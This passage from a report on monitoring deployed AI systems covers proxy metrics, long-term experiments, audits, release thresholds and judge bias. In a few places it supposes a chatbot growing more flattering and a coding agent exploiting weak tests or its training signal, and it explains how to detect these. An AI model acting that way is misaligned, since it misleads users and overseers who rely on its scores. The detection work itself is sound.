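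Larger tests measure the true outcome more precisely, so the proxy adds less. But in Chou's simulations, launching changes based on the proxy alone produced more false positives as tests grew, because a large test can detect a tiny effect on clicks that doesn't carry over to plays. The retailer couldn't copy the Netflix weights, but it could calculate its own if it had enough past tests.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that early and late effects usually point in the same direction, but changes to content quality were among the exceptions. When Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for one group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse,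 people first searched more to complete the same tasks, then gradually came back less often.

These outcomes concern how much people use a product rather than whether its answers are correct. But an operator that judged a chatbot by message count could make the same mistake as one that treated extra searches as a sign of success. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. The retailer could keep a random 5% of customers on the old version for two months after a release and compare their repeat contacts and returns with everyone else's.

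### Reading measures that disagree

Suppose satisfaction rises from 75% to 82% while completion stays at 65%. The system may have become faster, clearer or more flattering, or different customers may be answering the survey. To test the last possibility, the retailer can contact a random sample of customers from both periods and follow up until most reply. If satisfaction has also risen in this sample, experts can compare the accuracy of the old and new versions' answers to the same questions, without knowing which version gave which answer. Less accurate answers from the new version would point to flattery, while equally accurate ones would suggest that the service has become more pleasant to use.

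Suppose a retailer changes its handover rules, and escalations then fall from 20% to 15% while repeat contacts rise from 8% to 11%. The system may be failing to hand over customers who need a human, but courier delays could also make people write twice, and a new login system could link contacts that used to look like separate customers. To test whether the new rules caused the rise, the retailer can restore the old ones for a random tenth of its customers. If repeat contacts return to 8% in that group but stay at 11% among everyone else, the new rules caused the rise. If the rate stays at 11% in both groups, the cause lies elsewhere.

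**Completion and revert rates both rise.** Suppose the share of a coding agent's tasks that pass the tests rises from 70% to 80%, while the share of passing changes that programmers later revert rises from 4% to 7%. The agent may be exploiting weak tests or attempting harder work, or reviewers may have become less careful because they trust it. Comparing revert rates within each type of task tests whether harder work explains the increase. Experts can then review old and new changes to the same standard. If faults are as common as before among changes that passed the tests, but more common among those that reviewers accepted, careless reviewing is the likely cause.

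The operator must also decide whether the result is worse overall. Surviving changes have risen by 72, from 672 to 744, and reverted changes by 28, from 28 to 56. The result is worse only if a reverted change does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a surviving change does good.

**The known-good score holds and the audit worsens.** The system still passes 90% of the known-good cases, but auditors find failures in 38% of live conversations instead of 30%. Live requests may have become harder, a fault may affect only live traffic, or the auditors may have become stricter. The retailer can check whether the auditors' standards have changed by mixing 50 conversations from the earlier audit into the new batch without telling them. It can then run this month's requests through the accepted version in a test environment. If that version fails as often as the live system did, the requests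 are probably harder. If it fails much less often, the live system probably has a fault.

### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | What the measure has to get right | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily alarm | A change in quality, soon after it happens | Scheduled runs of the known-good set; charts of completion and escalation |
| Release approval | The level of quality, including rare and costly failures | Verifiable checks and an audit with extra risky cases |
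| Choice between close candidates | A small difference, with the same bias on both sides | The same cases for both, a separate audit of each, and later outcomes from an A/B test |
| Training signal | Quality, even after the model has adapted to the signal | Verifiable checks combined with other rewards; audits that play no part in training |

A daily alarm can use uncorrected scores. As long as the judge's error rates are constant, the Rogan-Gladen correction enlarges real changes and random variation by the same factor, so it doesn't make a decline easier to detect.

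A version should be approved for release only if the whole margin of error lies above a minimum level. If the retailer requires 80% good outputs and 172 of 200 audited outputs are good, the estimate is 86% with a lower limit of 81%, so the version passes. If 164 are good, the estimate is 82% but the lower limit is 77%, so it fails. High ratings shouldn't make up for a failed audit. Bodhwani and colleagues advise never approving a release on satisfaction alone, and OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its April 2025 update.

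When candidates are close, the judge should not come from the same company as any of them. Bodhwani and colleagues' main judge, a Claude model, favoured Claude agents over others by 0.75 points more on a seven-point scale than a judge from OpenAI did. That could easily reverse a close ranking. Sometimes auditing enough conversations to separate two candidates would cost too much. If audits of 300 conversations per candidate show a difference of two percentage points, give or take seven, the retailer might reasonably choose the cheaper version.

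A raw short-term measure can be a poor training target even if the model never learns to exploit it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing practice, although a forecast of long-term revenue built from early data estimated the effect on 18-month revenue well. The retailer should also keep its audits out of training so that it can independently detect when the signal and quality diverge.

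### What official guidance covers

The NIST report on monitoring deployed AI (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) mostly lists unsolved problems. Workshop participants wanted operators to record a baseline and set "deviation thresholds" that trigger a review, but the report does not recommend particular thresholds, sample sizes or error rates. It also leaves open how often to monitor and how to balance automated checks with human ones.

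One participant warned that people either ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. That fits the Amazon chatbot's mostly negative ratings but not the fundraising platform's mostly positive ones, so an operator has to measure which way its own ratings are biased. Participants also raised Goodhart's law and the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data is easy to get. A retailer with a detailed satisfaction dashboard and no audits would be an example of the streetlight effect.

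Another participant said it was unclear what the plan is once monitoring detects an anomaly. The retailer can settle this in advance by writing down, for each measure, the baseline, the threshold, who investigates and what that person may do. For example, if the nightly known-good run sets off an alarm, the engineer on duty might read the failed cases that morning and have permission to restore the previous version without waiting for a meeting.
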